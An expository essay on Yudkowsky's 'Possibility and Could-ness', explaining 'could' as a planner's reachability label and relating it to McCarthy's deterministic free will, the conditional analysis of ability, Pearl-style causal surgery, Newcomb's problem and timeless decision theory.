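# Yudkowsky's "Possibility and Could-ness" and the algorithmic reading of counterfactuals

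## Choice in a deterministic world, and how a simple planning program works

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008) is a short essay on free will that focuses on the word "could". Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted it on the blog Overcoming Bias on 14 June 2008. It is now on the forum LessWrong with the rest of his 2008 writing on free will, according to Reducing Suffering's *Why free will is not an illusion*, which describes how those posts changed a reader's mind that summer. The essay is part of a series headed "Solution to 'Free Will'" and follows a post on causality and moral responsibility. The next post, dated a day later, discusses the feeling that people have a faculty of choosing beyond their particular desires and reasons.

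"Possibility and Could-ness" opens with someone who carries a toddler out of a burning orphanage and says afterwards, "I could have decided not to." Most people would accept that sentence. But if determinism is true, the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Given how things stood before the fire, nothing but the rescue could have happened. What fact about the world, then, does the rescuer's sentence describe?

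Determinism may be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (incompatibilism holds that free will and determinism cannot both be real) treats determinism as an empirical claim, which would be false if the basic laws were probabilistic. Yudkowsky thinks this would not help the rescuer, who would hardly control a decision that came out at random. He concludes that people need a lawful world in order to determine their own decisions. This makes him a compatibilist, since he thinks choice and determinism can both be real, and the remaining task is to explain how.

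Yudkowsky planned to write about "Friendly AI", his term for artificial intelligence designed to be safe and beneficial. He wrote "Possibility and Could-ness" because he expected a reader to object that a machine "can't make choices", since it couldn't have done anything other than what it did. In a deterministic world the same objection applies to the rescuer, so anyone who raises it only against machines needs to explain what "could" means.

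### Describing "could" without the word

One of the essay's two methods of argument is a game Yudkowsky calls Rationalist's Taboo, in which players describe the thing in dispute without using the disputed word or its synonyms. He asks for the state of the world in which the rescuer could have left the child behind, and bans "could", "possible", "choose", "free", "will", "decide", "can", "able" and "alternative" from the answer. He applies the same test to apples. Anyone can check that there are three apples on a table, but it is harder to say which arrangement of particles makes it true that there *could* be four, or how that arrangement differs from a table with three apples where there could not be four. The question is harder still in a world with no agents, only apples and tables. He takes this difficulty as a clue that possibility belongs to the mind's map of the world and not directly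 to the world.

One early commenter, signing as James, replied that nobody thinks possibility is a state of the world, and that the challenge is like asking which note is the C major scale. Another, Tom McCabe, answered the challenge directly by saying that the table that couldn't hold four apples is the one wired to a pressure-sensitive detonator. McCabe's answer is stronger than it looks, because the wiring is a real physical difference and needs no observer. But the wiring determines what would happen if someone put down a fourth apple, so the description again includes a hypothetical action. The challenge does seem to show that "could" names no arrangement of matter by itself, but it doesn't explain where the notion comes from.

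Yudkowsky uses an approach from an earlier post, *Dissolving the Question*. Before trying to answer a question that has gone unanswered for centuries, he asks what happens in a mind to make the question arise. A good explanation describes a mechanism, and the test is whether a creature that ran it would end up puzzled in just the way people are.

Yudkowsky uses the example of a coin that someone has tossed and covered. An onlooker gives heads a probability of one half. The coin already shows heads or tails, so the one half describes the onlooker's information. If a second person peeks, that person's probability changes to one or zero, but the coin stays the same. Treating the one half as a property of the coin commits what he calls the Mind Projection Fallacy, the mistake of treating features of one's own thinking as features of the outside world. He proposes that possibility works the same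 way, and he takes his mechanism for it from some of the oldest programs in artificial intelligence.

### A planner at work

A planner is a program that searches for a series of actions leading from a starting state to a goal state. The programmer supplies the start, the goal and a set of actions, each of which is a rule for turning one state into another. The search can run backwards from the goal, forwards from the start, or from both ends until the two meet. *Possibility and Could-ness* concentrates on forward search, called forward chaining. The program keeps a growing collection of states it has found a path to, and labels each one "reachable from START". It has a plan once the goal has this label.

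A small case makes the procedure concrete. A hungry walker stands on a clifftop with a banana in a closed rucksack. Five states matter:

- A: on the clifftop, hungry, banana in the rucksack (the start)
- B: on the clifftop, hungry, banana in hand
- C: at the foot of the cliff
- D: on the clifftop, fed, banana gone (the goal)
- E: on the clifftop, fed, banana still in hand

There are three actions. Taking out the banana leads from A to B. Eating it leads from B to D. Stepping off the cliff leads to C from anywhere on the clifftop, and no action leads out of C.

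| Step | What the planner does | States with the label "reachable" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Labels the starting state | A |
| 1 | Applies "take out the banana" to A | A, B |
| 2 | Applies "step off the cliff" to A | A, B, C |
| 3 | Applies "eat the banana" to B, finds the goal and stops | A, B, C, D |

The output is the plan "take out the banana, eat the banana".

At steps 1 and 2 the program relies only on the list of actions available at A, which includes opening a rucksack and stepping off a cliff. It needs no proof that the walker can do either. Yudkowsky points out that a planner that required further justification for each basic action would have no space to search. Every other label depends on these basic actions. B has its label because a basic action leads there, and D has one because B does and eating leads from B to D. In Yudkowsky's own examples, throwing a rock makes a broken window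 reachable, and someone who knows the way from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, knows a way to drive from San Jose to Berkeley, though perhaps not the shortest.

State C, the foot of the cliff, gets the same "reachable" label as B, although the plan never goes near it. The label means only that a path to the state exists, not that anyone wants to take it or ever will. The program finishes its search before the walker moves. The procedure involves no chance, so the same start, goal and actions, in the same order, produce the same labels and the same plan on every run. The walker never steps off the cliff in any of these runs, but the program always labels the foot of the cliff reachable. Yudkowsky identifies this label with "could".

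### Ruling states out in bulk

Five states are easy to search, but realistic problems have far too many to check one by one. People cope partly by dismissing whole classes of states at once, which Yudkowsky thought the planning programs of 2008 did poorly. His example uses three boards, each with one square missing and 24 left. The task is to cover at least one board with twelve dominoes, each of which covers two neighbouring squares. A planner could start laying dominoes on the first board and label a great many arrangements as reachable, but it would never find the goal among them.

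Colouring the squares can rule out some boards without a search. If we colour them alternately grey and yellow, like a chessboard, every domino covers one square of each colour, so twelve dominoes cover twelve grey squares and twelve yellow. A full five-by-five board has 13 squares of one colour and 12 of the other. If the missing square is of the scarcer colour, 13 and 11 remain, so at most eleven dominoes fit and two squares of the same colour are left over. Only the third of Yudkowsky's boards has equal numbers, so the other two can't be covered. Equal numbers don't guarantee a covering, so a search is still needed to find one on the third board.

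In 1964 John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, wrote a memo on a closely related puzzle, *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures*. *John McCarthy's Home Page* describes the task as proving that dominoes cannot cover a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corner squares removed. Those corners are the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

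Proofs of physical impossibility prune a search in the same way. An inventor who knows that classical mechanics forbids perpetual motion doesn't need to try out arrangements of gears and can work on batteries instead. Yudkowsky supposes that the mind has a label for physically impossible states too, which he writes as `worldState.possible == 0`. In the clifftop case, state E would get this label, because eating a banana uses it up. State C would not, even though an outsider with the program's code and inputs could prove that the walker will stay on the clifftop. The planner doesn't have that proof while it is still searching, so it can't use it to rule out C.

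### McCarthy's deterministic free will

Nearly forty years earlier, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) had based a formal definition on that last point. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, they wrote that free will takes on "an acute but concrete form" for anyone who builds a reasoning program. Such a program must decide by comparing the results of its possible actions. It must also be able to prove that it can take these actions, in an exact sense of "can", while accepting that it is deterministic. Because the program has not computed in advance what it will do, McCarthy and Hayes thought it was right to count a result as achievable if some sequence of the program's outputs would bring it about.

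To define "can" precisely, they pictured the world as a network of simple machines that send each other signals, where each machine's next state depends on its present state and the signals it receives. To find out what one machine can bring about, they cut its outgoing lines and send signals of their choice to the other machines in its place. If any sequence of signals produces a result, the machine can produce it. In their example, three machines all start in state 0. Machine 2 adds to its own state whatever machine 1 sends, plus twice whatever machine 3 sends. Machine 1 first sends a 2, so machine 2 goes from state 0 to state 2. Its state never decreases after that, so it is never 1. If machine 1's line is cut and a 1 is sent instead of the 2, machine 2 enters state 1. Machine 1 therefore can put machine 2 into state 1, but won't. Machine 3 can't, because the 2 from machine 1 still arrives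 when machine 3's line is cut.

McCarthy (2000) returned to the example in *Free Will – Even for Robots*, under the motto "I can, but I won't", which he credited to his daughter Sarah at the age of four. The paper keeps a difficulty that he and Hayes had noticed, which is that what a person can do depends on where one draws the boundary between the person and the environment. If the boundary is at the joints, a man can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would carry him over. If it is where the nerves enter the muscles, he cannot, though he can ride a unicycle without ever having learned. If it is further in, between the will and the store of knowledge, he cannot dial the President's secret number because he does not know it. McCarthy concluded that there is no single best notion of "can", and that people use several, sometimes in one sentence.

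This definition looks only at a machine's position in the network. A machine that considers nothing "can" do just as much as a thoughtful one in the same place, which makes it an odd basis for free will. McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, a text he kept revising until 2005, therefore added a requirement about what goes on inside. The agent must compute its possible actions and their consequences, then pick the action whose consequences it prefers. In his notation, Result(a, s) is the situation that follows if action a occurs in situation s. A theory of Result is non-deterministic, because it gives the outcome of every action and leaves open which action occurs. The choice rule closes the gap:

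Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = a1 if the actor prefers Result(a1, s) to Result(a2, s), and a2 otherwise.

With the added axiom that the actor does whatever Choose returns, the theory as a whole is deterministic. McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who prefers more money to less. Action A1 would leave him with two million dollars and A2 with one million, so John does A1. Without the premise about A2, the action he rejects, nobody can derive what John will do. The clifftop planner made no such comparison, since it stopped at the first path to its goal.

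McCarthy added that the situations an agent computes are rough descriptions, never full states of the world. "On the clifftop, fed" is one such description. He thought that working out what kind of thing these situations should be was part of the problem of building human-level AI.

The requirement concerns inner structure, so behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system meets it. A noughts-and-crosses program that compares moves has this simple free will, but one that looks up each position in a stored table does not, even if the two play identically. McCarthy suggested an experiment for apes that makes a memorised table unlikely. A lever sends a prize bouncing past six baffles, towards the ape or towards a rival. The baffles have 64 possible settings. If an ape trained on 32 of them and then handled the other 32 without further trial and error, it would presumably be working out the prize's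 path in its head.

In *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, McCarthy (2006) also located the feeling of freedom in the agent's situation after it has calculated its choices and before it has settled on one. Yudkowsky's explanation is very similar, although *Possibility and Could-ness* does not mention McCarthy. They differ on disastrous actions, such as jumping off a cliff. McCarthy observed that people often discard the obviously disastrous actions before they start comparing, and he counted only the remaining actions as things one can do. In the 2000 paper, he had written that in one sense he could climb onto his own roof and jump off, and in another he couldn't. Yudkowsky counts jumping off the cliff among the things he could do, "if, for some reason, I wanted to".

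## "Could" as a label in a search over actions

Yudkowsky counts the jump because of how he thinks people acquire the idea of "could". *Possibility and Could-ness* proposes that the human brain runs an instinctive planner which, like the clifftop program, keeps track of the states it has found a path to. People don't perceive the label itself, only a feeling of "I can get there", as when they look over a maze and pick out the points that connect to the entrance.

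The trouble arises because the brain also labels some states as ruled out. People who hear that the world is deterministic take this to mean that every action except one is impossible, so they put the "ruled out" label on actions that their planner has already marked as reachable. The labels conflict, and it seems that we must give up either physics or freedom. Yudkowsky thinks we can keep both, because the labels are only records that a search program keeps. But the options feel like part of the world, much as the one-half chance of heads seems to be a property of the covered coin.

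Yudkowsky supports this psychological claim only by arguing that such a planner would produce the puzzle, and he offers no experiments.

### Why the search has to include the cliff

Suppose we give the clifftop planner preferences instead of a goal, so that it has to compare results. Being fed on the clifftop scores 10, and lying at the foot of the cliff scores minus 1,000. To keep things short, the banana is already in the walker's hand and only two actions are left. The program then runs as follows:

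1. Suppose this program returns "eat". The walker ends up fed, which scores 10.
2. Suppose this program returns "step off". The walker ends up at the foot of the cliff, which scores minus 1,000.
3. The first score is higher, so return "eat".

The supposition in line 2 was always going to be false, but the program still has to evaluate it, because its answer depends on the results of both actions. If the foot of the cliff scored 50, the same code would return "step off". Yudkowsky remarks that nobody can save computing power by writing a decision algorithm that directly outputs the only action it can output. Someone could write a one-line program that prints "eat", but they would first have to make the comparison themselves to know that eating was better.

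For this reason he advises against saying "I could achieve X". He prefers "I could reach state X by taking action Y, if I wanted". His example is a character called NonSuicidalGuy, whose brain will never choose to jump. Yudkowsky accepts both of these sentences:

- He could jump off the cliff.
- There is no possibility of his ending up on the ground below.

The first is relative to the man's own search, which has jumping on its list of actions. The second is about physics and holds for every observer, including him. There needn't be a fence or any other simple obstacle. A complicated fact about what his brain will and won't choose is enough. (One commenter, hxka, noticed that the second sentence also assumes he can't reach the ground without choosing to jump.)

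### Ability, probability and the feeling of freedom

"Could" expresses a probability in "I could have a heart attack at any time" and an ability in "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to." Yudkowsky thinks people confuse these two senses because both apply during a decision. Someone who is still weighing an action hasn't ruled out taking it, so they give it at least a small probability.

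Outside a decision, something can be possible in one sense and not the other. NonSuicidalGuy may know himself well enough to give his own jump zero probability, yet he could still jump if he wanted to. A heart attack has some probability for almost everyone, but hardly anyone can have one at will. Determinism bears on the probability sense, since an observer who knew everything about the man's brain would give the jump zero probability, but it doesn't remove any actions from his list.

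The distinction is easy to lose. A reader commenting on *[SEQ RERUN] Grasping Slippery Things*, a discussion page for one of Yudkowsky's follow-up posts, suggested that "X is possible" means "I ran a simplified simulation of X and it produced no error". On this reading, the billionth digit of pi could be zero, because a rough mental picture of the calculation ends in "some digit". This works well for the probability sense, but as an account of ability it has the strange result that people would lose abilities as they came to know themselves better. A simulation detailed enough to include every neuron would produce an error for every action but one.

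In *The Ultimate Source*, the next post in the series, Yudkowsky combines the label with uncertainty to explain the feeling of freedom. He suggests that people feel free when they believe they can carry out each of several actions without interference, don't yet know which they will take, and are still judging the consequences by their emotions and morals. Defined this way, the feeling is usually accurate, though it would be mistaken in someone who hadn't noticed that their cell door was locked. People don't have the feeling when a decision is so forced that they were never uncertain about it.

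In the same post, Yudkowsky argues against the idea that a free agent must be the "ultimate" source of a decision, with nothing earlier fixing it. Suppose someone who grew up on superhero comics runs into the burning orphanage. The comics helped shape that person, but the comics' writers never imagined this fire or agonised over what to do about it, so the decision wasn't the writers'. Yudkowsky sees no conflict between "my upbringing caused it" and "my decision caused it", because events have many causes.

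He also explains why people come to believe that something beyond their motives makes their choices. Each motive looks resistible when they examine it alone. The rescuer would have left the orphanage to burn if that had been the only way to prevent a nuclear war, so empathy doesn't compel her. She may conclude that something else made the decision, even though her motives together were enough to determine it.

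### Does "reachable" just mean "able to be reached"?

Joseph Knecht, a persistent critic in the comments, pointed out that "reachable" means "able to be reached", and "able" was on Yudkowsky's own list of banned words. He added that Yudkowsky had just devoted a post to criticising another reader, partly for using the word "realizable".

Yudkowsky replied that the word didn't matter and changed it to "fizzbin". The planner's rule for applying the label is what matters. The planner labels every action, as well as the reliable consequence of anything already labelled.

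A machine can follow this rule without any concept of ability. Yudkowsky compared such a machine to a shepherd who keeps track of a flock without a concept of number, by dropping a pebble into a bucket for each sheep that leaves the fold and taking one out for each that returns.

Knecht accepted the pebbles as a real explanation of number, but he thought that fizzbin still divided states into those it was possible to label and those it wasn't. Another commenter, Nick Tarleton, answered that there are only the states the algorithm labels and the states it doesn't. A third, Cyan, added that the label can be wrong, since people often mark physically impossible things as reachable, and some of them get hurt or die as a result. That seems to settle the complaint about the word, because a label that people can attach to impossible things is not the same as possibility.

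The rule does contain the word "consequence", however, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that the program therefore needs a causal model on which it can perform "surgery". In surgery, the program sets one variable by fiat and works out what the variables that depend on it would then be. The same operation produces counterfactuals, which are statements about what would be true if something false were true. His rule therefore explains "could" in terms of "would", so anyone who finds "he would fall if he jumped" as puzzling as "he could jump" still needs an account of the surgery.

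### "If I wanted" and "if 1 = 2"

Knecht also objected to the words "if I wanted". In elementary logic, an "if" sentence with a false first part is true whatever comes after it, so "if 1 = 2, the moon is made of cheese" is true but empty. Knecht argued that under determinism, a person who didn't want to jump couldn't have wanted to, so "I could jump, if I wanted" would be as empty as "I could jump, if 1 = 2".

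Yudkowsky answered that anyone can see at once that 1 isn't 2, whereas people don't know which of their options is real until they choose. "Apart from that, no difference," he wrote. Setting quantum physics aside, he also called the options a person doesn't choose "logically impossible".

He conceded more than he needed to, because determinism rules out the man's wanting to jump only given the actual past. A slightly different past that led to a different wish involves no contradiction, and we can ask what would have followed from it. Tarleton made the related point that "I" is loose enough to cover an imaginary Knecht who doesn't want to save children, while nothing similar can make 1 equal 2. It is also true that if the man had wanted to jump, he would have fallen, and false that he would have floated, whereas anything follows from 1 = 2.

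Another commenter, poke, complained that by this reasoning Mars could be anywhere in its orbit "if it wanted". Yudkowsky's account distinguishes Mars from an agent making a choice. Nothing in Mars works out where different orbits would lead and then picks one, so Mars has no list of options for "could" to describe.

The objection is harder to answer for a program that reasons about its own output. Its code and inputs fix what it returns as firmly as arithmetic fixes the sum of two numbers. "Suppose this program returns 'step off'" is then an impossible supposition, and a conditional that starts from it is a *counterpossible*. The program's ignorance explains how it can make the supposition without reaching a contradiction. But it doesn't determine which consequences the program should draw, so Knecht's objection still stands on that narrower point.

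### Options that no search has listed

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different worry in the comments. Yudkowsky says that "could" is what it feels like to have *found* a chain of actions leading to a state, but people could do many things that never cross their minds, such as jumping off a cliff in a clown suit. A clever search program also skips most of its options. If only the options a search examines count as possible, Aaronson asked, does a slow, exhaustive algorithm have more choices than a fast one?

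Suppose a walker has to choose between left and right ten times in a row, and every sequence of turns leads somewhere different. An exhaustive search labels all 1,024 destinations. A quicker program that compares both turns at each junction, keeps the better one and discards the other examines only 20 states. The paths and the walker's ability to follow them are the same in both cases, so the walker could reach all 1,024 destinations with either program.

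Yudkowsky did not answer in the thread, but one possible answer is that "could" covers every state the labelling rule would reach if it ran to the end, even if it stops earlier. "Could" then applies to all 1,024 destinations for both walkers. Aaronson made a similar suggestion, that Yudkowsky should talk about an internal "state space" rather than the algorithms that search it. The drawback is that "could" no longer describes what happened in anyone's head. It depends instead on a list of actions and their results, which brings it close to the definition McCarthy and Hayes gave for their network of machines.

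Aaronson's objection therefore counts against the claim that "could" *means* "my search has labelled this", but not against the claim about the feeling of freedom. The example may even support that second claim, since nobody feels free to jump in a clown suit until someone mentions it.

### The person who cannot bring herself to choose

A commenter called Robin Z, who had taken a university course on free will, told Yudkowsky that his position was almost exactly "classical compatibilism". Both views rely on the condition "if I wanted". G. E. Moore gave a careful version of the idea in 1912. He observed that he could have walked a mile in twenty minutes that morning but could not have run two miles in five, although he had done neither. Moore suggested that "I could have" often means "I should have, if I had chosen", which is compatible with every event having a cause. He wasn't sure that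 this was all free will required.

Philosophers call this the *conditional analysis*. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a person has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. Other versions replace "tried" with "chose" or "wanted".

J. L. Austin attacked Moore's version in a 1956 lecture. An ordinary "if" sentence implies its contrapositive, so "if it rains, the match is off" implies "if the match is on, it isn't raining". But "I can if I choose" doesn't imply "if I can't, I don't choose to", so its "if" must have a different function. Austin also described a golfer who misses a very short putt and insists that he could have holed it. It is false that he would have holed it if he had tried, because he did try and missed. One possible reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that the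 golfer has a general ability to sink such putts and lacked only the specific ability on that occasion. Mandelkern quotes a remark by Austin that the problem of "can" keeps coming back.

The more damaging objection is about people who cannot choose. In *Human Freedom and the Self*, Roderick Chisholm (1964) considered a murderer who would have done otherwise if he had chosen to. Chisholm argued that if the murderer couldn't have chosen to, he couldn't have done otherwise, even though the conditional is true. Keith Lehrer gave an example in 1968 that doesn't depend on determinism. Someone offers him a bowl of candy containing small red sugar balls, which he has a pathological aversion to, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would have taken one if he had chosen to, but he can't bring himself to choose one, so he is "utterly unable to touch one".

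Donald Davidson tried to repair the analysis by replacing "chose" with "had desires and beliefs that gave a reason for the action". The repair doesn't work for Lehrer's character, whose aversion prevents the desire as well as the choice.

Yudkowsky says that "I could jump off the cliff, if I chose to" is true even when it is physically impossible for him to choose it. Chisholm and Lehrer use this combination of a true conditional and an impossible choice as a counterexample. If Yudkowsky means to state what makes an ability claim true, his account gives the wrong answer in Lehrer's candy example.

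The search account does better as an explanation of where the idea of "could" comes from. Lehrer's case is compatible with the claim that a planner produces the feeling that we could do something, and a planner may even explain why the case is confusing. The aversion might act when the brain scores its options, so that taking a red ball stays on the list with a terrible score. The person would then think, "I could, but I can't face it." Or the aversion might remove the action from the list before the brain compares options, as McCarthy thought people do with obvious disasters, and the person would simply think, "I can't." The same person might easily say both, but explaining why someone says each sentence doesn't settle which is true.

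The post about ultimate sources contains material for a better answer. The rescuer would act differently if, for instance, a nuclear war were about to start next door. The clifftop walker might jump if someone were drowning below. Lehrer's character wouldn't take a red ball for any ordinary reason. So one could say that a person can do something if their decision process would return that action for a suitable range of facts and wishes.

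Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, gives a similar definition for decision theory. An agent can do something if some available decision would bring it about, and a decision is available if some "possible variation" in the agent's beliefs and desires would produce it. Schwarz admits that this is a little vague, and leaves open whether wanting to touch the spider on the wall is a "possible variation" for someone with severe arachnophobia. The same question applies to Lehrer's candy example, and Yudkowsky's "if I wanted" doesn't settle it either.

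### Possibilities at the level of agents

Yudkowsky places alternative possibilities in the mind that does the searching, while Christian List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treats them as real features of agents. List holds that free will requires goal-directed agency, alternative possibilities to choose from, and control over the resulting action. Determinism threatens the alternative possibilities, and his answer to that threat depends on how finely one describes the agent.

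In a deterministic world, a complete physical description of the clifftop walker allows only one next step. "On the clifftop, hungry, banana in hand" is a much coarser description that fits an enormous number of physical states. From some of them the walker eats the banana, and from others he puts it back in the rucksack, so the coarse state has at least two possible futures. List argues that the coarse level is the one that matters for free will.

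List argues that the best explanations of what people do require options, against the sceptic who says that the second future only reflects our ignorance of the particles. Economists, for example, explain a purchase by assuming that the buyer compared it with other things they could have bought. He argues that the success of such explanations is evidence that the options are real, just as the success of explanations that use gravity is evidence for gravity.

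The two views differ on a chess computer. Yudkowsky's "could" and McCarthy's simple free will both apply to it because it compares moves. List denies that it has free will because we can explain it equally well as a fixed rule that turns each position into the next, without mentioning choice. He concedes in a footnote that stating the rule may still require the program's scoring of moves, which would bring choice back in. He is willing to ascribe free will to more complex systems when explanations without agency become "practically infeasible". Whether a system has free will then depends partly on how good the available explainers are, which is awkward for List because he holds that these capacities are not just a matter of how an observer sees the system.

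NonSuicidalGuy is also a difficult case for List. If the coarse description includes the man's settled wish to stay alive, there may be no physical state that both fits it and leads to a jump. List says he predictably orders a non-alcoholic drink at every restaurant and still has the capacity to choose otherwise. To say the same of NonSuicidalGuy, List would have to leave the man's wishes out of the description, or count jumping as an option simply because explaining the man's behaviour as a choice requires an alternative.

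## Choosing which part of a causal model to alter

The clifftop planner could predict where stepping off would lead because its programmer had supplied a rule for it. Most agents have no such list of rules and have to predict the results of their actions from a general picture of the world, which may include facts about themselves, such as how they make decisions. "Possibility and Could-ness" doesn't explain how to do this. In the "fizzbin" exchange, Yudkowsky said only that the program needs a causal model on which it can perform surgery.

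Anna Salamon, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, took up the question in a 2009 series of LessWrong posts meant to investigate the issues in his essay more thoroughly. The posts grew out of an exercise from about a year earlier, when Yudkowsky asked her and Steve Rayhawk to try to solve Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about prediction discussed below. He wanted to know, among other things, whether other people would independently arrive at a theory he hadn't shown them.

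Salamon writes about *could/would/should algorithms*, which list alternatives a1, a2, ..., an, estimate the payoff U(ai) they would get if they took each one, and take the one with the highest estimate. The clifftop program that scored "eat" at 10 and "step off" at minus 1,000 is an example.

Salamon found four things about these algorithms puzzling. First, they are common, since people work roughly this way, as do some animals and many programs that play games or draw up schedules, so the design is presumably useful. Second, it isn't clear why agents that "consider alternatives" should do better than others. Each is a deterministic system that goes through a single sequence of physical movements, so it doesn't seem to have several real options from which thinking could pick the best. Third, the definition allows any invented list of actions and payoffs. A chess player's estimates must have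 some useful property that invented ones lack, but Salamon didn't know what it was. Fourth, an agent that is bound to choose a1 supposes something impossible when it asks about a2. It needs a sense of "if" that lets it combine a2 with its other beliefs without concluding that the laws of physics would break.

One commenter replied that nothing is counterfactual for an agent that hasn't decided yet, because the agent doesn't know which action it will take. Yudkowsky amended this to say that the agent mustn't know in advance which action is *best*. An agent that did whatever it expected to do might shoot itself because it was told it would, making the prediction true. Another commenter compared such an agent to a calculator that displays "whatever I display for 2 + 2", which is correct whatever number comes up.

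Ignorance lets the agent consider a2, but turning this into a definite procedure is harder because an agent may know its own code and inputs exactly. It is then uncertain only about what output they produce. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, since it assigns probability one to every logical consequence of a certainty. A commenter who made this point in 2009 called the formal treatment of uncertainty about logical facts an unsolved problem.

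### Surgery on a causal graph

In *Decision theory*, Salamon (2009) took her method from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal graphs. A causal graph has a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. Each node has a table that lists the probability of each of its values, given the values of its immediate causes. In her example, the season affects whether a day is sunny, and sunshine and the day of the week both affect how many people go to the beach.

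To evaluate "If last Wednesday had been sunny, there would have been more beach-goers", she goes through these steps:

1. Keep the day of the week at Wednesday.
2. Set the weather to "sunny" and ignore the arrow that runs into it from the season.
3. Leave the other probabilities as they were and calculate the number of beach-goers to expect.

Cutting the arrow in step 2 prevents the supposition from changing the probabilities of its causes. *Learning* that a day was sunny makes summer more likely, but *setting* the weather to "sunny" leaves the probability of summer unchanged. If the graph also had a node for sea temperature, which depends on the season, observing sunshine would make warm water more likely, but setting the weather to "sunny" wouldn't.

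The cut also deals with Salamon's last puzzle, at least inside the model. Once the agent removes the rule that fixes its action, it can suppose that it does a2 without contradicting anything left in the graph.

A commenter pointed out that Pearl calls this procedure an *intervention*, written P(y | do(x)), which concerns a single altered world. Pearl reserves "counterfactual" for questions that also draw on what actually happened. Asking whether my headache will go away if I take an aspirin is a question about an intervention. Suppose I take the aspirin and the headache goes away. Whether I would still have the headache if I hadn't taken it is a counterfactual question, because the recovery is evidence about what kind of headache it was. The correction applies to Salamon's sentence too. If last Wednesday's beach was oddly crowded for a grey day, perhaps because of a festival, the imagined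 sunny Wednesday should also have the festival. An agent that is still choosing hasn't seen the results of its action, so an intervention is usually all it needs.

### Newcomb's problem with three different cuts

Pearl's method doesn't determine which node an agent should set when it considers an action. Salamon compared three candidates on Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A very reliable predictor called Omega presents an agent with two boxes. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would take only box B, and nothing if Omega predicted that it would take both. Omega makes its prediction and fills the boxes before the agent chooses.

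Suppose first that the agent sets the node for its own *action*. Surgery removes any arrows into that node, so Omega's prediction keeps whatever probability it had before. If q is the probability that box B is full, the agent expects:

- $1,000,000 × q from taking box B alone
- $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 from taking both

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 for every value of q. This is the reasoning of causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe the theory as the academic standard.

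The agent could instead set the node for its *innards*, meaning the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions. Omega predicts the action by scanning this circuitry, so arrows run from the innards to both the prediction and the action. Suppose Omega is right 99 per cent of the time. Innards that lead the agent to take only box B then bring an expected $990,000, while innards that lead it to take both boxes bring $1,000 plus a one per cent chance of a million, or an expected $11,000, so the agent takes only box B. This is the better choice whenever Omega's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent.

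Salamon's remaining candidate is the *output of the abstract computation* that the agent carries out. If Omega predicts by simulating the agent, the agent and the simulation run the same computation, and its output determines both the action and the prediction. The calculations give the same results as they did for the innards, so the agent again takes one box.

A one-shot prisoner's dilemma shows the difference between altering an agent's innards and altering its computation. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In Salamon's version, the agent plays against Clippy, a machine that cannot scan the agent's circuitry but may be running the same algorithm.

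If an agent sets its innards, the causal model has no arrow from them to Clippy's move. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, where p is the probability that Clippy cooperates, so the agent defects. If the agent instead sets the output of its algorithm, it also changes Clippy's move, provided that Clippy runs the same algorithm. An agent that is sure of this expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Salamon says only that the match has to be likely enough. With these payoffs, cooperating is better by 1 if the algorithms match and worse by 1 if they don't, so the agent cooperates whenever it thinks a match is more likely than not.

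### A calculation as a cause

Salamon credits the idea of cutting at the computation to Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), a summary that he posted that August. His rule is to choose as though you control the output of the computation you are carrying out, wherever else it runs. Written out, the agent picks the action A with the highest value of

Σ Utility(O) × P(this computation returns A □→ O | rest of the universe),

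where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O. The box-arrow means that the agent sets the computation's output to A by surgery and reads off how likely O then is.

Yudkowsky argues that a piece of mathematics can be treated as a cause. His example is two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Suppose we know the exact physical state of each one at the start. Under the usual rules for causal graphs, we should not be able to learn anything about one calculator from the other, because we already know everything that could have influenced them both. But if we hear that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, we conclude that the one on Venus does too. Both displays depend on the product, which we hadn't worked out and which the physical graph omits. Yudkowsky therefore gives the product its own node, with an arrow to each display. The node also gives sensible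 results when the hardware is unreliable, since we trust two calculators that show 56,088 over a third that shows 56,086.

Yudkowsky also objects that cutting the model at the action leads to bad predictions. Suppose half of all earlier players found box B full, and an agent uses that figure for q. It will expect $501,000 from taking both boxes, but an accurate Omega will nearly always leave it with $1,000. A defender of causal decision theory can reply that an agent who knows it is a two-boxer should set q very low. That corrects the prediction, but the agent still takes both boxes.

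The post links back to "Possibility and Could-ness", and Yudkowsky says this theory was already in the background when he wrote about free will in 2008. The agent takes the starting state of its computation as given, including its upbringing and everything else that shaped it, and varies only the output. In his terms, upbringing determines *which* person makes the decision, but the decision is still up to that person. He thought stating the theory explicitly would dispose of the question of free will and leave no doubts. That was too optimistic, because he admits in the same post that his rules for building the graphs are incomplete.

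Yudkowsky presents timeless decision theory as a simple extension of causal graphs in the fuller paper *Timeless Decision Theory*. He and Nate Soares later developed a successor, *functional decision theory*, which also evaluates an action by supposing that the decision procedure produces a different output.

### Which nodes change with the computation?

The two calculators are an easy case, since both obviously do the same sum. Yudkowsky had no general account of how to draw the graph when one computation reasons about another without simulating it exactly, or when it is unclear how closely two computations match.

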